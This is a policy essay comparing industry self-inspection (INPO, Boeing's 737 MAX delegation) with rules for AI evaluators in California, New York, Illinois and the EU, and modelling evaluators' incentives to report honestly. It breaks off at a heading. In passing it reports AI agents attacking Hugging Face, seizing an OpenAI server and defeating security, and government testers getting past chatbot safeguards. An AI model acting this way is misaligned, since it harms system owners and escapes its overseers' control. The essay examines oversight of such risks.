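In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Later that year the utilities that owned America's nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another. They already had a public regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses plants, keeps its own inspectors at each one and can shut them down. INPO was supposed to push its members beyond what the NRC's rules required.

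INPO describes its methods in its part of the NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report*, published in May 2026. Each plant hosts a major visit about every two years. A full peer review brings 18 to 25 experts, many of them from other utilities, who examine areas including maintenance and fire protection and watch the operators handle simulated emergencies. They give the plant an overall mark from 1 to 5 and tell the utility's chief executive the results in person. Follow-up reviews check whether the plant has fixed the problems found.

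Members pay dues that cover most of INPO's budget of about $110 million. They also lend it staff for 18 to 24 months at a time, and INPO expected another 650 people for short assignments in 2025. These staff take what they learn about other plants back to their own. If this were the only system of inspection, its independence would be doubtful, because inspectors may be inspected the following year by the people they are assessing.

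INPO's ratings matter partly because executives care what their peers think. In Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010), an executive said, "When the CEO of INPO calls you, you call him back immediately." Insurance adds a financial reason. Members have told INPO to give its evaluation reports to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which the utilities jointly own and which looks for problems that could affect a plant's insurability. Federal rules require plants to carry about $1 billion of property insurance, so an owner can't easily ignore a bad report. INPO may also suspend a member. Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme, had no comparable way to put pressure on its members.

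The NRC's *Memorandum of Agreement* (2007) with INPO sets out how they work together. In regular calls, INPO tells the NRC which plant events it considers significant. INPO expects utilities to let NRC inspectors read its evaluations at the plant, and lets NRC managers read them at its offices in Atlanta. NRC staff may observe evaluations. In return, the NRC keeps INPO's proprietary documents from the public and tries not to repeat INPO's inspections. The NRC pursues INPO's findings itself only when a safety problem is significant and it has no other reasonable way of doing its job.

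INPO gives the NRC useful information, but the NRC's powers don't depend on INPO. Their agreement is not legally binding, and the NRC may depart from it whenever its duties require. It can't skip warning plants about a problem solely because INPO has already warned them, and it avoids citing INPO's training documents as a way to comply with NRC rules. Plants must also report serious events directly to the NRC, some within an hour.

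*Hostages of Each Other*, Rees's 1994 study of the nuclear industry after Three Mile Island, gives INPO much of the credit for improvements in safety. Rees calls INPO's method "communitarian regulation", in which members of an industry come to share standards and hold one another to them. The title refers to the utilities' belief that an accident at any plant could ruin all of them.

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how this worked alongside the NRC. INPO criticised the plant's management for years without much effect. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the utility's directors a scathing assessment, and the utility's top executives soon left. The company didn't change until the NRC used a power INPO lacked. This does not refute Rees, since INPO's diagnosis helped determine what happened next, but it suggests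 that peer pressure works better when a regulator backs it.

INPO's effect on plant safety is also hard to measure. It reports a large fall in unplanned shutdowns, but NRC rules, better equipment and the owners' wish to sell more electricity also helped reduce them. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten through the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin lining. Neither INPO's reviews nor the NRC's inspections had caught the damage, and a second inspectorate is less useful when it misses the same problems as the first.

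Local critics disliked the secrecy. In a letter to one of New York's senators, a citizens' coalition called Retire Nine Mile One complained that the NRC had handed some of its monitoring to INPO, which did not have to share its findings. The NRC turned down another constituent's request for INPO's reports. In 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the NRC could withhold INPO reports it had received voluntarily, if INPO would not normally release them to the public. The reading room in Atlanta also reduces what an agency has to disclose, because the agency can read a report there without keeping a copy.

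The industry argues that managers will be more honest with inspectors who keep their findings confidential, and this is probably right. Some information is public. The NRC publishes minutes of its coordination meetings, and *Summary of the 2021 Annual Coordination Meeting on Nuclear Training Topics* (Cowdrey, 2021) records one that the public could observe. But people who live beside a plant still can't learn whether INPO rated it 1 or 4. They have to trust that the NRC has read the report and will act if necessary.

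INPO's influence over the nuclear industry may be weakening. E&E News' *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* explains that INPO's system is based on the premise that one accident could ruin every nuclear company. Every American utility with a nuclear plant is a member, but the Society of Environmental Journalists' *A Critical Moment For The Nuclear Safety Policeman* reports that several start-ups are reluctant to join. A new company with little money may worry more about surviving the year than about the industry's reputation.

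### Boeing's employees and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has never had enough engineers to check every part of every aircraft, and the law has long allowed it to delegate some of the work. It authorises certain employees of a manufacturer to check designs against its rules. Boeing pays the employees who do this at its plants, but they are supposed to act for the FAA. The FAA appointed them until 2009, when Boeing began to choose and manage them itself. About 45 FAA staff oversaw roughly 1,500 people in Boeing's programme.

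The FAA delegated more of the 737 MAX's certification to Boeing as the work progressed. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that Boeing's representatives were initially responsible for 28 of 87 certification plans, and by November 2016 for 79 of 91. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could automatically push the nose down. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and faulty readings triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. The pilots could not regain control, and 346 people died.

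The *Final Committee Report* on the MAX, which Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure published in September 2020, examined what Boeing's representatives had known. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and described the result as "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Four representatives knew about the test, but the investigators found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. In 2013 a representative agreed to present MCAS as part of an existing function, which Boeing hoped would avoid extra certification work and pilot training. In 2016 another asked colleagues about faulty sensor data and repeated MCAS activation, the problems that later caused the crashes, but did not take his concerns to the FAA.

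In some of these cases, representatives followed the rules and still did not tell the FAA something it badly needed to know, which may be the most worrying finding. Many representatives also felt pressure from their employer. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of those who responded perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

Some of the FAA's weaknesses came from its reluctance to use its legal powers, not from delegation. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure also found that FAA managers had sided with Boeing against their own experts, including over lightning protection on the 787. In a draft survey of the agency's safety staff, 49% of respondents doubted that it would deal with safety concerns, and 43% thought it delegated too much.

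Other reviewers were less critical of the system. FreightWaves' *Experts’ review defends FAA certification process that approved 737 MAX* describes a five-person committee that found certification effective but wanted reforms, including better ways to identify risk. Sam Graves, the senior Republican on the House committee, thought the five-person committee's finding disproved the claim that the system was broken. The two assessments may both be right, because a process can work well for most aircraft and fail when a manufacturer withholds information about a new feature.

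The Democrats who had led the House inquiry responded to its findings with a bill to reform certification (DeFazio and Larsen, 2020). Congress passed a version in December 2020 that kept delegation but returned some control over it to the FAA. The law required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information, gave the FAA the power to approve who could serve as a representative, and prohibited companies from interfering with representatives. The FAA must also review new safety-critical features itself before it delegates work on them.

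The FAA had already stopped letting Boeing issue the final safety certificates for individual MAX aircraft when a panel blew out of a nearly new MAX in flight in January 2024. The FAA then limited Boeing's production. In February an expert panel reported that Boeing had reduced the opportunities to retaliate against representatives but could still do so through decisions on pay and layoffs, which made it hard for them to be independent. The FAA allowed Boeing to resume issuing some of the certificates only in September 2025.

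### When a private programme strengthens the regulator

INPO strengthened public oversight, while single-disease programmes and Boeing's representatives often did not. The three histories suggest that for a private programme to strengthen oversight, the regulator must be able to act without it and must receive its important findings, and the companies must have a reason to care about one another's accidents. Three cases are too few to treat these conditions as more than reasonable guesses.

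The Nuclear Regulatory Commission could shut the Peach Bottom nuclear plant even if the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the industry's own safety body, disagreed. The Federal Aviation Administration had a similar legal power, but it had come to depend on Boeing's staff for the knowledge it needed to use that power. Many health ministries lacked both money and staff.

AI meets this condition only in part, because some of the public bodies that deal with developers have no binding powers. Even the EU AI Office, which has such powers, pays METR for technical help. It is sensible for a regulator to buy in expertise, but doing so becomes a problem if officials can't tell when METR is wrong. They would then depend on METR much as the FAA depended on Boeing's engineers.

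In the nuclear case, INPO's duty to pass on its findings is weaker than one might expect. It shares them under a non-binding agreement, but plants have a separate legal duty to report serious events, so the NRC learns of an accident even if INPO says nothing. Boeing's representatives formally acted for the FAA inside the company, yet Congress had to add a disclosure duty after the crashes. Health programmes often sent their findings first to Geneva or Washington.

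AI developers have some legal reporting duties, but their embedded evaluators have no announced right to take findings to a regulator. Legislators could copy the nuclear arrangement and let officials read an evaluator's full report while keeping it from competitors. It would be better to also set a date or a test for when the public may read it, because secrecy under the nuclear arrangement has lasted more than 40 years.

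The utilities shared an interest in safety partly because the law gave each of them a financial reason to care how the others trained their operators. The newsletter writer Reddy explains that the Price-Anderson Act makes every operator contribute if the damage from a major accident at any plant exceeds the private insurance. The maximum is now about $166 million for each reactor, so a company with ten reactors could owe almost $1.7 billion for an accident at another company's plant.

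AI developers face no such bill. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic owed nothing and might have gained customers. Developers do share a reputation to some extent, because one terrible accident could lead to strict rules for all of them. But most utilities had a regional monopoly when they founded INPO, so they could share lessons without losing business, whereas AI developers compete for the same customers and guard their trade secrets. Start-ups and developers abroad could also decline to join an industry safety body, as some nuclear start-ups would like to.

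*Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* is more hopeful. It draws eight lessons from aviation and nuclear power and argues that groups such as the Frontier Model Forum can make good use of companies' expertise. One of the models that the research organisation RAND proposes for AI security is an industry-led consortium that certifies companies. Such a body would be useful, but a developer could ignore it unless somebody important, such as an insurer or a large customer, required its certificate.

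### Paying to study one's own danger

A more basic limit of the health comparison is that an AI developer creates the danger its safety programme studies, whereas the Gates Foundation did not cause malaria. A donor that finds more malaria than expected has a good reason to raise more money, but a developer that finds its model more dangerous than expected may have to delay a product. The developer's control over what evaluators see and publish is therefore more troubling than a health donor's control over a clinic's accounts. It is closer to the conflict of interest facing auditors and credit-rating agencies, whose clients pay them. Philanthropic funders of AI safety are more like health donors, unless they own shares in the developers.

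This difference also gives the state an advantage that health ministers never had. When the United States withdrew its money, African ministers could not pause the spread of the virus while they found someone else to pay for treatment. A developer can stop releasing models, so a regulator with power over releases could require it to pay for safety work before each one. The developer could not escape that requirement by withdrawing its money.

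## Which laws put private evaluators under public authority?

The European Union's AI Act already gives a regulator some power over releases, but no American law discussed here does. American states have mostly regulated what developers must publish and report, and have only recently begun to make rules about evaluators. California law now defines an independent evaluator, and the state will soon have a register of auditors, but no developer there has to hire one.

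### What developers must tell California

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also publish a report on each new model and send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in using their models internally. Those summaries and incident reports are exempt from public-records requests. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

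The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) explains the thinking behind SB 53. Legislators may entrench bad rules if they act too early, or leave the public exposed if they wait. Because companies know the most about the technology, the law leaves it to them to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check their claims. The evidence should then help legislators write better rules.

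California's SB 53 relies more on developers' own reports than on independent checks. A developer must describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but the act does not require it to use any. An earlier version would have required independent audits from 2030, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, but legislators removed that requirement. The Office of Emergency Services can read what a company sends, but the act gives it no power to test a model.

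SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The bar for reporting is high. According to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026), an incident must involve deaths, injuries or a catastrophic risk that has materialised, such as the theft or destruction of more than $1 billion. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around its controls, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and did not happen in a test designed to provoke such behaviour. Lawyers could dispute whether this provision covers the attack on Hugging Face, which happened during a test of hacking.

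### How SB 813 lost its commission

Fathom, the nonprofit that sponsored SB 813, originally wanted private bodies to do much more than the law now provides for. According to the official summaries reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the first version of the bill, from 2025, would have had the attorney general designate private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" for renewable three-year terms. These bodies would have certified AI models as safe and withdrawn certificates from models that no longer met their requirements.

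If a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person could show otherwise. Developers would therefore have had a strong reason to hire a certifier and to look for a lenient one.

By January 2026 the bill no longer included the presumption, and a new state commission would designate the private bodies, renamed independent verification organizations (IVOs). Fathom argued that IVOs could adapt to new technology faster than ordinary regulators, and compared them to the private board that sets American accounting standards. According to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026), Fathom and 21 individuals supported the bill. Its opponents included business groups such as TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, as well as the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and the Consumer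 Attorneys of California, whose members sue companies. TechNet complained that the scheme was far-reaching yet lacked clear incentives. The complaint about incentives had some merit because the presumption had been removed.

The June version gave the commission more to do. Its seven members would have included representatives of large and small AI businesses, workers and civil society, an academic expert on AI safety, and the attorney general or a delegate. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), this public body would have written two standards for private evaluators to apply. A system would have met the minimum standard by obeying Californian law and the advanced one by substantially exceeding the law's requirements.

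Legislators removed the commission and both standards on 24 August and stated that nobody has to hire an IVO before developing or releasing an AI system. The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade association, welcomed these changes the next day but still opposed the bill. The Senate approved the final text by 37 votes to none, and Governor Newsom signed it on 9 September.

Fathom's role fits the earlier concern about private groups designing public oversight, but Fathom got much less than it asked for. The amendments removed public control as well as private privilege, because the commission would have decided what assessors had to look for.

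### What the two Californian laws require

The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives nearly all its duties to California's Government Operations Agency. By 1 January 2028, the agency must decide how organisations can apply to become independent verification organisations (IVOs), what qualifies them, and when it will suspend or terminate their status. The grounds for losing that status must include conflicts of interest, cybersecurity lapses and false statements in audit reports. The agency must also convene working groups on standards, which will include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

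An IVO may accept payment from the developer it assesses, at reasonable market rates, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. It must have no "operational or management dependence" on the developer. Apollo Research already imposes similar rules on itself, but a public agency can enforce these.

Each IVO must report every year to the agency and the legislature on its methods, its funding and any changes to its governance. It does not have to report what it found in anyone's models. An IVO may redact trade secrets and security details, but it must then explain the redactions as far as it safely can and keep the full version for five years.

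AB 1405, which Newsom signed the same day, applies to a wider group of auditors. According to the official summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the agency must open a public registry by 1 January 2029, and from that date nobody may sell or conduct a "covered" AI audit without registering. Covered audits are those that assess whether a company has the internal controls it needs to comply with state law. A broader study, such as METR's work on the pace of Anthropic's research, might well fall outside the definition.

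Registered auditors may not seek or accept a job with a company while auditing it, and may not audit a company if they have a financial interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their judgement. An earlier draft required a 12-month gap between working for a company and auditing it, whichever came first. The weaker rule lets an auditor take a job with a company as soon as the audit ends. Members of the public can report misconduct, and the agency can investigate, remove an auditor from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general.

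Suppose the Pathogen Desk, the imaginary nonprofit that tests whether models help amateurs make viruses, applies to become an IVO. It sends the agency its scientists' qualifications and a description of its tests. Three developers help fund the Desk, so the agency has to decide whether the Desk depends on them too much. Once designated, the Desk finds that a new model would help an amateur make a dangerous virus. It tells the developer, which releases the model anyway. The agency could revoke the Desk's designation if it had lied in its application, but SB 813 gives the agency no right to see the finding or power to delay the model's release.

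The laws therefore put evaluators under public authority before doing much to regulate the companies they evaluate. This order is defensible because a state that wants to make audits compulsory needs to know which auditors it can trust. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, told CIO Dive that she expected the laws to be a first step towards a system with more required audits.

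### What California's advisers propose

On 18 September, Newsom signed the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which cites AI agents that had worked, sometimes together, to defeat companies' security. He told the agency to carry out SB 813 and AB 1405 faster than the statutes require and to recommend stronger laws within two months. The subjects he named included outside evaluators and an emergency "kill switch", both of which were in SB 1047, the bill he vetoed in 2024.

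The result was *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, published in November. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists the four outside advisers. They include Rob Reich, the political theorist whose objections to philanthropic power came up earlier, and Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins professor who works on new forms of AI regulation. Their report contains only proposals, most of which would need legislation.

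The report recommends that the state set baseline standards for large developers. Licensed IVOs would turn these standards into tests and run them on models during training and use. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, IVOs would have to give state regulators their unredacted findings. CalMatters adds that the state could revoke the licence of an IVO that lacked independence or expertise, and should consider assigning evaluations itself instead of letting developers choose their own evaluators. In the Pathogen Desk example, regulators would learn about the virus finding directly from the Desk.

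The report also recommends cutting the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours and widening the range of reportable incidents. On 5 July 2026, six days before the attack on Hugging Face began, OpenAI found that agents had taken control of one of its internal servers. If a wider law had counted this as a reportable loss of control, a 15-day deadline would have let OpenAI wait until 20 July, a week after the attack ended, while a 48-hour deadline would have required a report by 7 July. That would have given state officials four days' warning, though they might not have understood the report or known what to do about it.

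The most controversial proposal would let state officials order a company to halt a model if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that humans would lose control of it. The order would take effect at once, and the company could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the danger and lift the order when the danger had passed. The Office of Emergency Services would then investigate.

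Officials would need good information very quickly to use this power well, and much of it would probably come from the IVOs. Developers might then be less open with the IVOs than they are with evaluators who cannot punish them. The report also recommends extending whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees, which may help.

Some of the report's other ideas are less convincing. It suggests a surcharge on the fees that developers pay auditors, to fund a public computing service called CalCompute. This would make audits more expensive and raise nothing from METR's work, because METR charges no fees. The report also covers only catastrophic risk, so it has little on discrimination or lost jobs, though it argues that a system of credentialed auditors would make it easier to test for those harms later.

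Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers, and legislators can introduce bills from 7 December. Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, Tino Cuéllar, said the company was encouraged. TIME's *California AI Policy Report Warns of ‘Irreversible Harms’* reported in 2025 that Cuéllar had co-led the expert group Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047. He also co-wrote the Carnegie study of SB 53. California has relied on advice from someone who now represents a company it regulates, though this doesn't discredit the advice.

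Anthropic proposed terms for compulsory evaluation in a June policy framework, which the Assembly committee quotes at length. Each large developer would have six months from the enactment of a law to start using at least one qualified evaluator. The evaluator would see the company's unredacted risk report and publish a review of it, which would also assess whether the redactions in the public version were appropriate. It could not reveal confidential details such as a model's architecture, but would otherwise be largely free to publish. The developer would still hire its own evaluator, whereas California's advisers want the state to consider choosing the evaluator.

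In an essay published alongside the framework, Amodei compared AI models to aircraft and proposed a regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), with power to block or reverse releases. The FAA delegated much of the certification work on the 737 MAX to Boeing before two of the planes crashed. Legislators who adopt the comparison should therefore decide at the outset which tests the regulator must be able to repeat with its own staff.

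### Illinois and New York

Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028, a step California is considering. Auditors' customers will then include companies that would never have invited an evaluator in, as well as the developers most willing to be examined.

The Illinois and California laws could complement each other. California has to finish its rules for designating IVOs by the beginning of 2028, when Illinois starts to require audits. A developer might choose a Californian IVO for its Illinois audit because the designation would make the result more credible. SB 813 also directs the Californian agency to limit duplicate work, where practicable, by accepting reports prepared for substantially similar requirements. But neither state controls the other's rules, and an annual audit may come too late for a model that a developer has already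 replaced.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is closer to SB 53. Large developers must publish how they manage serious risks and must report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. The act does not require an outside audit. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

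It does, however, create an AI office inside the state's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. The department will still need to hire people who understand AI models, but its staff are already used to reading confidential records and questioning companies about them.

### European powers over developers and evaluators

Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025, sets out one way to meet these duties. Signing it is voluntary. Meta declined to sign that summer but must still comply with the act.

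Signatories commit to testing their models for serious risks and to having qualified, independent outsiders evaluate them as well. A developer can skip the outside evaluation if its model is at least as safe as a similar one already assessed, or if it searched early, for example through a public call lasting 20 working days, and found no one qualified. The second exception is realistic because there are few good evaluators, but it could also become an excuse, so the Commission should look carefully at any company that uses it often.

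The developer chooses the evaluators. It must include their available reports in what it sends the EU AI Office about each model, but only as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow. Developers have a large say in those obligations, so an agreement like Transluce's with OpenAI could limit what reaches the AI Office through this route. After release, signatories must also give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to their models, including versions with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies under the first exception.

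The Commission doesn't have to rely on the Code. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the act against developers of general-purpose models, mainly through the AI Office. It would normally proceed in stages:

1. Under Article 91 it can demand documents and other information.
2. Under Article 92 it can evaluate a model if that information is insufficient, or to investigate a serious risk at EU level. It can appoint independent experts to do the work and demand access to the model, including its source code.
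3. Under Article 93 it can require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
4. Under Article 101 it can fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum fine would be €1.2 billion, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53. The Commission can also fine a company for refusing it access for an evaluation. The Commission is itself accountable to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which can cancel, reduce or increase any fine.

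Article 92 gives private experts the combination of access and public authority that METR lacked at OpenAI. Independent experts are likely to be hard to find, because METR and some of the others the AI Office might appoint already work with developers under the agreements described earlier. The Office would have to check them carefully for conflicts of interest.

The act is also less clearly suited to models used only inside a company, because its duties mainly cover models on the European market. The agents in the 2026 incidents caused damage during tests. The Commission can ask a developer how it tests a model it intends to sell in Europe, but may find it harder to do so for a model the developer says it will never release.

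### Congress and an international statement

The Frontier Act would put testing requirements for AI models into US federal law. Its supporters come from both parties and include Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. Ted Lieu, a Democrat who co-chairs the House AI caucus, called for a committee vote in September, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. If the bill hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

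The next Congress may be more interested. Senator Maggie Hassan, the incoming chair of the Senate homeland security committee, plans an early hearing on AI and wants legislation quickly. She had asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, to investigate. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that GAO investigators got past the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in less than 12 hours of testing on each, and obtained information that could help someone carry out an attack. The GAO acknowledged running too few trials to compare the products. Its staff tested only public versions, so they could not have found the problems that METR found inside Anthropic. But they did not need anyone's permission and reported to elected representatives, which suggests that public bodies could do more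 of this testing themselves.

Congress could also undo much of what the states have done. In 2025 Republicans proposed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, which the Senate rejected 99 to 1. On 20 March 2026 the White House published a policy framework recommending that Congress give the federal government authority to override state AI rules, according to Tech Jacks Solutions. In November CalMatters still described a lack of federal AI rules, so state laws remain the main binding rules written for advanced models in the United States.

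A national law would hold developers to one set of tests and give residents of every state the same protection. When Newsom signed the two Californian bills, OpenAI called them a step in the right direction but said it would prefer federal requirements. The law's content would matter more than whether it was federal. A federal law that set a minimum would let Illinois keep stricter audits, but one that replaced state laws with voluntary commitments would remove those audits before the first had taken place.

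Nearly 30 countries have backed a joint statement calling for independent evaluation of AI, according to the Finnish foreign ministry. The statement does not require anyone to give evaluators access, but it may help governments agree on what to ask for. David Lametti, Canada's ambassador to the United Nations, suggested that mid-sized countries and California could combine their economic influence to persuade the largest companies to follow such guidelines. Matt O'Shaughnessy of CDT thought an international framework would be very hard to create before the United States had one of its own.

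### Are compulsory audits premature?

The Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, opposed SB 813, arguing mainly that auditing methods are immature. It thought California should first decide which uses of AI need an outside check and what the check should cover. Otherwise the state might favour methods that turn out to be poor, or endorse inexperienced assessors. SB 813 does not require assessors to have a minimum record of past assessments or recognised accreditation. The association preferred international standards and impact assessments, which companies write themselves.

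The concern about giving weak assessors the state's endorsement is valid, and the agency could address it by requiring applicants to show that their tests work. The wider argument for waiting is less persuasive, because evaluators improve their methods by using them. Anthropic itself argued in 2024 that the way to learn what a testing regime should look like was to build a prototype. An impact assessment is also useful, but a developer will probably leave out any danger it has overlooked.

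The association also feared that voluntary audits would become compulsory in practice. Under SB 813, failing to meet a standard does not by itself create liability, but when somebody sues over harm from an AI system, a court may treat an audit under an identified standard as relevant, though not conclusive. A cautious company might therefore buy an audit in case it needs one in court. Legislators removed the stronger legal reward in the original bill, so this is one of the few reasons a reluctant developer has under SB 813 to hire an IVO.

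Another objection is cost. O'Shaughnessy and his colleagues warn in their guidelines that a proper evaluation may need experts in cybersecurity, privacy, mental health, bias and physical safety, and should also examine the incentives inside the company. Few organisations can assemble such a team. A Senate committee also expected potentially significant costs for the state's justice department under an early version of SB 813, and estimated that a day in court would cost about $10,500 in staff time.

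These sums are trivial for the largest developers. SB 53 applies its main duties only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, but SB 813 has no such threshold. A start-up's customers could expect an IVO's report even though the law does not require one, and the expense would burden the start-up far more than it would OpenAI. The agency could reduce this burden by writing separate, simpler criteria for assessing less capable models.

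O'Shaughnessy also worries that companies will do the minimum if they undergo an assessment only because the law requires it, which may make it harder for assessors to win support for deeper changes. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the Assembly member who wrote AB 1405, has a similar worry about weak requirements, since companies might test models merely to reassure the public. She thinks strong legal duties can prevent this. Both are probably right about some companies. A developer that already wants to find its faults may well learn less from a compulsory checklist than from a good consultant. Without a legal requirement, though, less willing developers may learn nothing. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy think tank, suggests that evaluators share their results so that others can judge the quality of their work.

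Even a strict audit law may not produce candid reports if the evaluator depends on the company to invite it back. Bauer-Kahan said evaluators tell her they have to be careful because they want to be let back in. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies. SB 813 and AB 1405 forbid the more obvious conflicts of interest, but the law can do little about this pressure as long as developers choose their own evaluators.

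### Who controls an evaluation

The table compares the Californian and European arrangements for outside evaluation. It omits SB 53 and the RAISE Act because they require developers to disclose information rather than requiring outsiders to evaluate them.

| | California's SB 813 and AB 1405 (enacted) | California's November 2026 report (proposals) | EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Commission evaluation under the AI Act (in force) |
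|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the evaluator? | The developer, if it wants one; the state designates IVOs and registers auditors | The developer or possibly the state, from licensed IVOs | The developer | The Commission |
| Who pays? | The developer may pay, at market rates | Developers | Normally the developer | The Commission |
| Who sets the standard? | The state for who qualifies; IVOs propose their own tests | The state; IVOs turn its standards into tests | The developer, within the terms of the Code | The AI Act, as the Commission and courts apply it |
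| Who sees the full report? | The developer | State regulators and the developer | The developer; the AI Office, as far as confidentiality allows | The Commission |
| Who can punish? | The state can suspend or remove an evaluator; a bad result carries no penalty for the developer | The state could revoke an IVO's licence and order a model's shutdown | The Commission, if the developer has also broken the AI Act | The Commission can fine the developer and restrict or recall the model |

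## Who should choose, pay and check the evaluators?

Under most of the arrangements described so far, a developer chooses its own evaluator. People can object to this without assuming that evaluators are dishonest, because an evaluator that reports bad news may lose a client, while one that plays it down will probably go unpunished.

### What a bad report costs

Suppose a developer pays an evaluator to test a new model, and the evaluator expects to earn another $6 million from that developer over the next few years. The evaluator finds that the model is dangerous. If it reports this, there is a 50% chance that the developer will take its business elsewhere, so reporting has an expected cost of $3 million. If it passes the model instead, there is a 5% chance that somebody will discover the false pass, which would cost the evaluator $10 million in fines, damages and lost clients. The expected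 cost of lying is $0.5 million, so the evaluator expects to be $2.5 million better off if it passes the model.

Two reforms change these sums. A third party, such as a regulator, could assign evaluators to developers, so that developers could not drop an evaluator over an unwelcome report. The regulator could also order back-checks, in which a second, independent team repeats a sample of the evaluator's tests. The table assumes that back-checks raise the chance of detection to 40%.

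| Arrangement | Expected cost of an honest bad report | Expected cost of a false pass | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer chooses, no back-checks | $3 million | $0.5 million | False pass, by $2.5 million |
| Third party assigns, no back-checks | $0 | $0.5 million | Honesty, by $0.5 million |
| Developer chooses, back-checks | $3 million | $4 million | Honesty, by $1 million |
| Third party assigns, back-checks | $0 | $4 million | Honesty, by $4 million |

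Assignment alone makes honesty only slightly cheaper for the evaluator than dishonesty. A developer could cancel the difference by quietly promising the evaluator consulting work worth a little over $0.5 million. With back-checks as well, it would have to offer more than $4 million. Back-checks can also make honesty cheaper without assignment, provided that the chance of detection is above 30%.

However, somebody must be willing to impose the penalty. In *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, the policy analyst Keller Scholl notes that the accountants of FTX, the failed cryptocurrency exchange, were fined just $745,000. He adds that governments have avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few remain. A government with only a handful of competent AI evaluators would have the same reason to spare them. If evaluators expected to be penalised for only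 one in four detected false passes, the expected cost of a 40% chance of detection would fall from $4 million to $1 million, and a false pass would again be profitable wherever the developer still chose its evaluator.

### Evaluators that charge no fee

METR takes no fees from developers, but a nonprofit like it could still lose access to the next model, along with the research, publicity and perhaps grants that come with access. If these are worth $6 million to it, the calculation is the same as before. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, METR has disclosed that its work on unreleased models and its free use of developers' products give it an incentive to maintain "a cordial relationship with AI companies".

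The pressure also affects the terms that evaluators accept. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, the biosecurity nonprofit, five working days with GPT-6 Astra before its release, but SecureBio got four. AEF-1, the standard that several evaluators have adopted, says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

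Some remedies work differently for these nonprofits. Paying evaluators from a central fund would not make METR more independent of developers, because developers don't pay it now. Assigning evaluators to developers would help only if the evaluators also had a right of access that the developer could not withdraw. A $10 million fine would take most of the contributions METR received in 2024, so a regulator would probably hesitate to impose it.

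On the other hand, a nonprofit's donors pay for findings they can trust, and they may stop giving if they learn of a false pass. A nonprofit therefore seems less likely to lie outright than to soften its wording. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack admitted that concern about future invitations had affected their drafting. No back-check could have detected this, because a back-check can show that a test result was wrong but not that an evaluator softened "serious concern" to "some concern".

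### The Gujarat experiment

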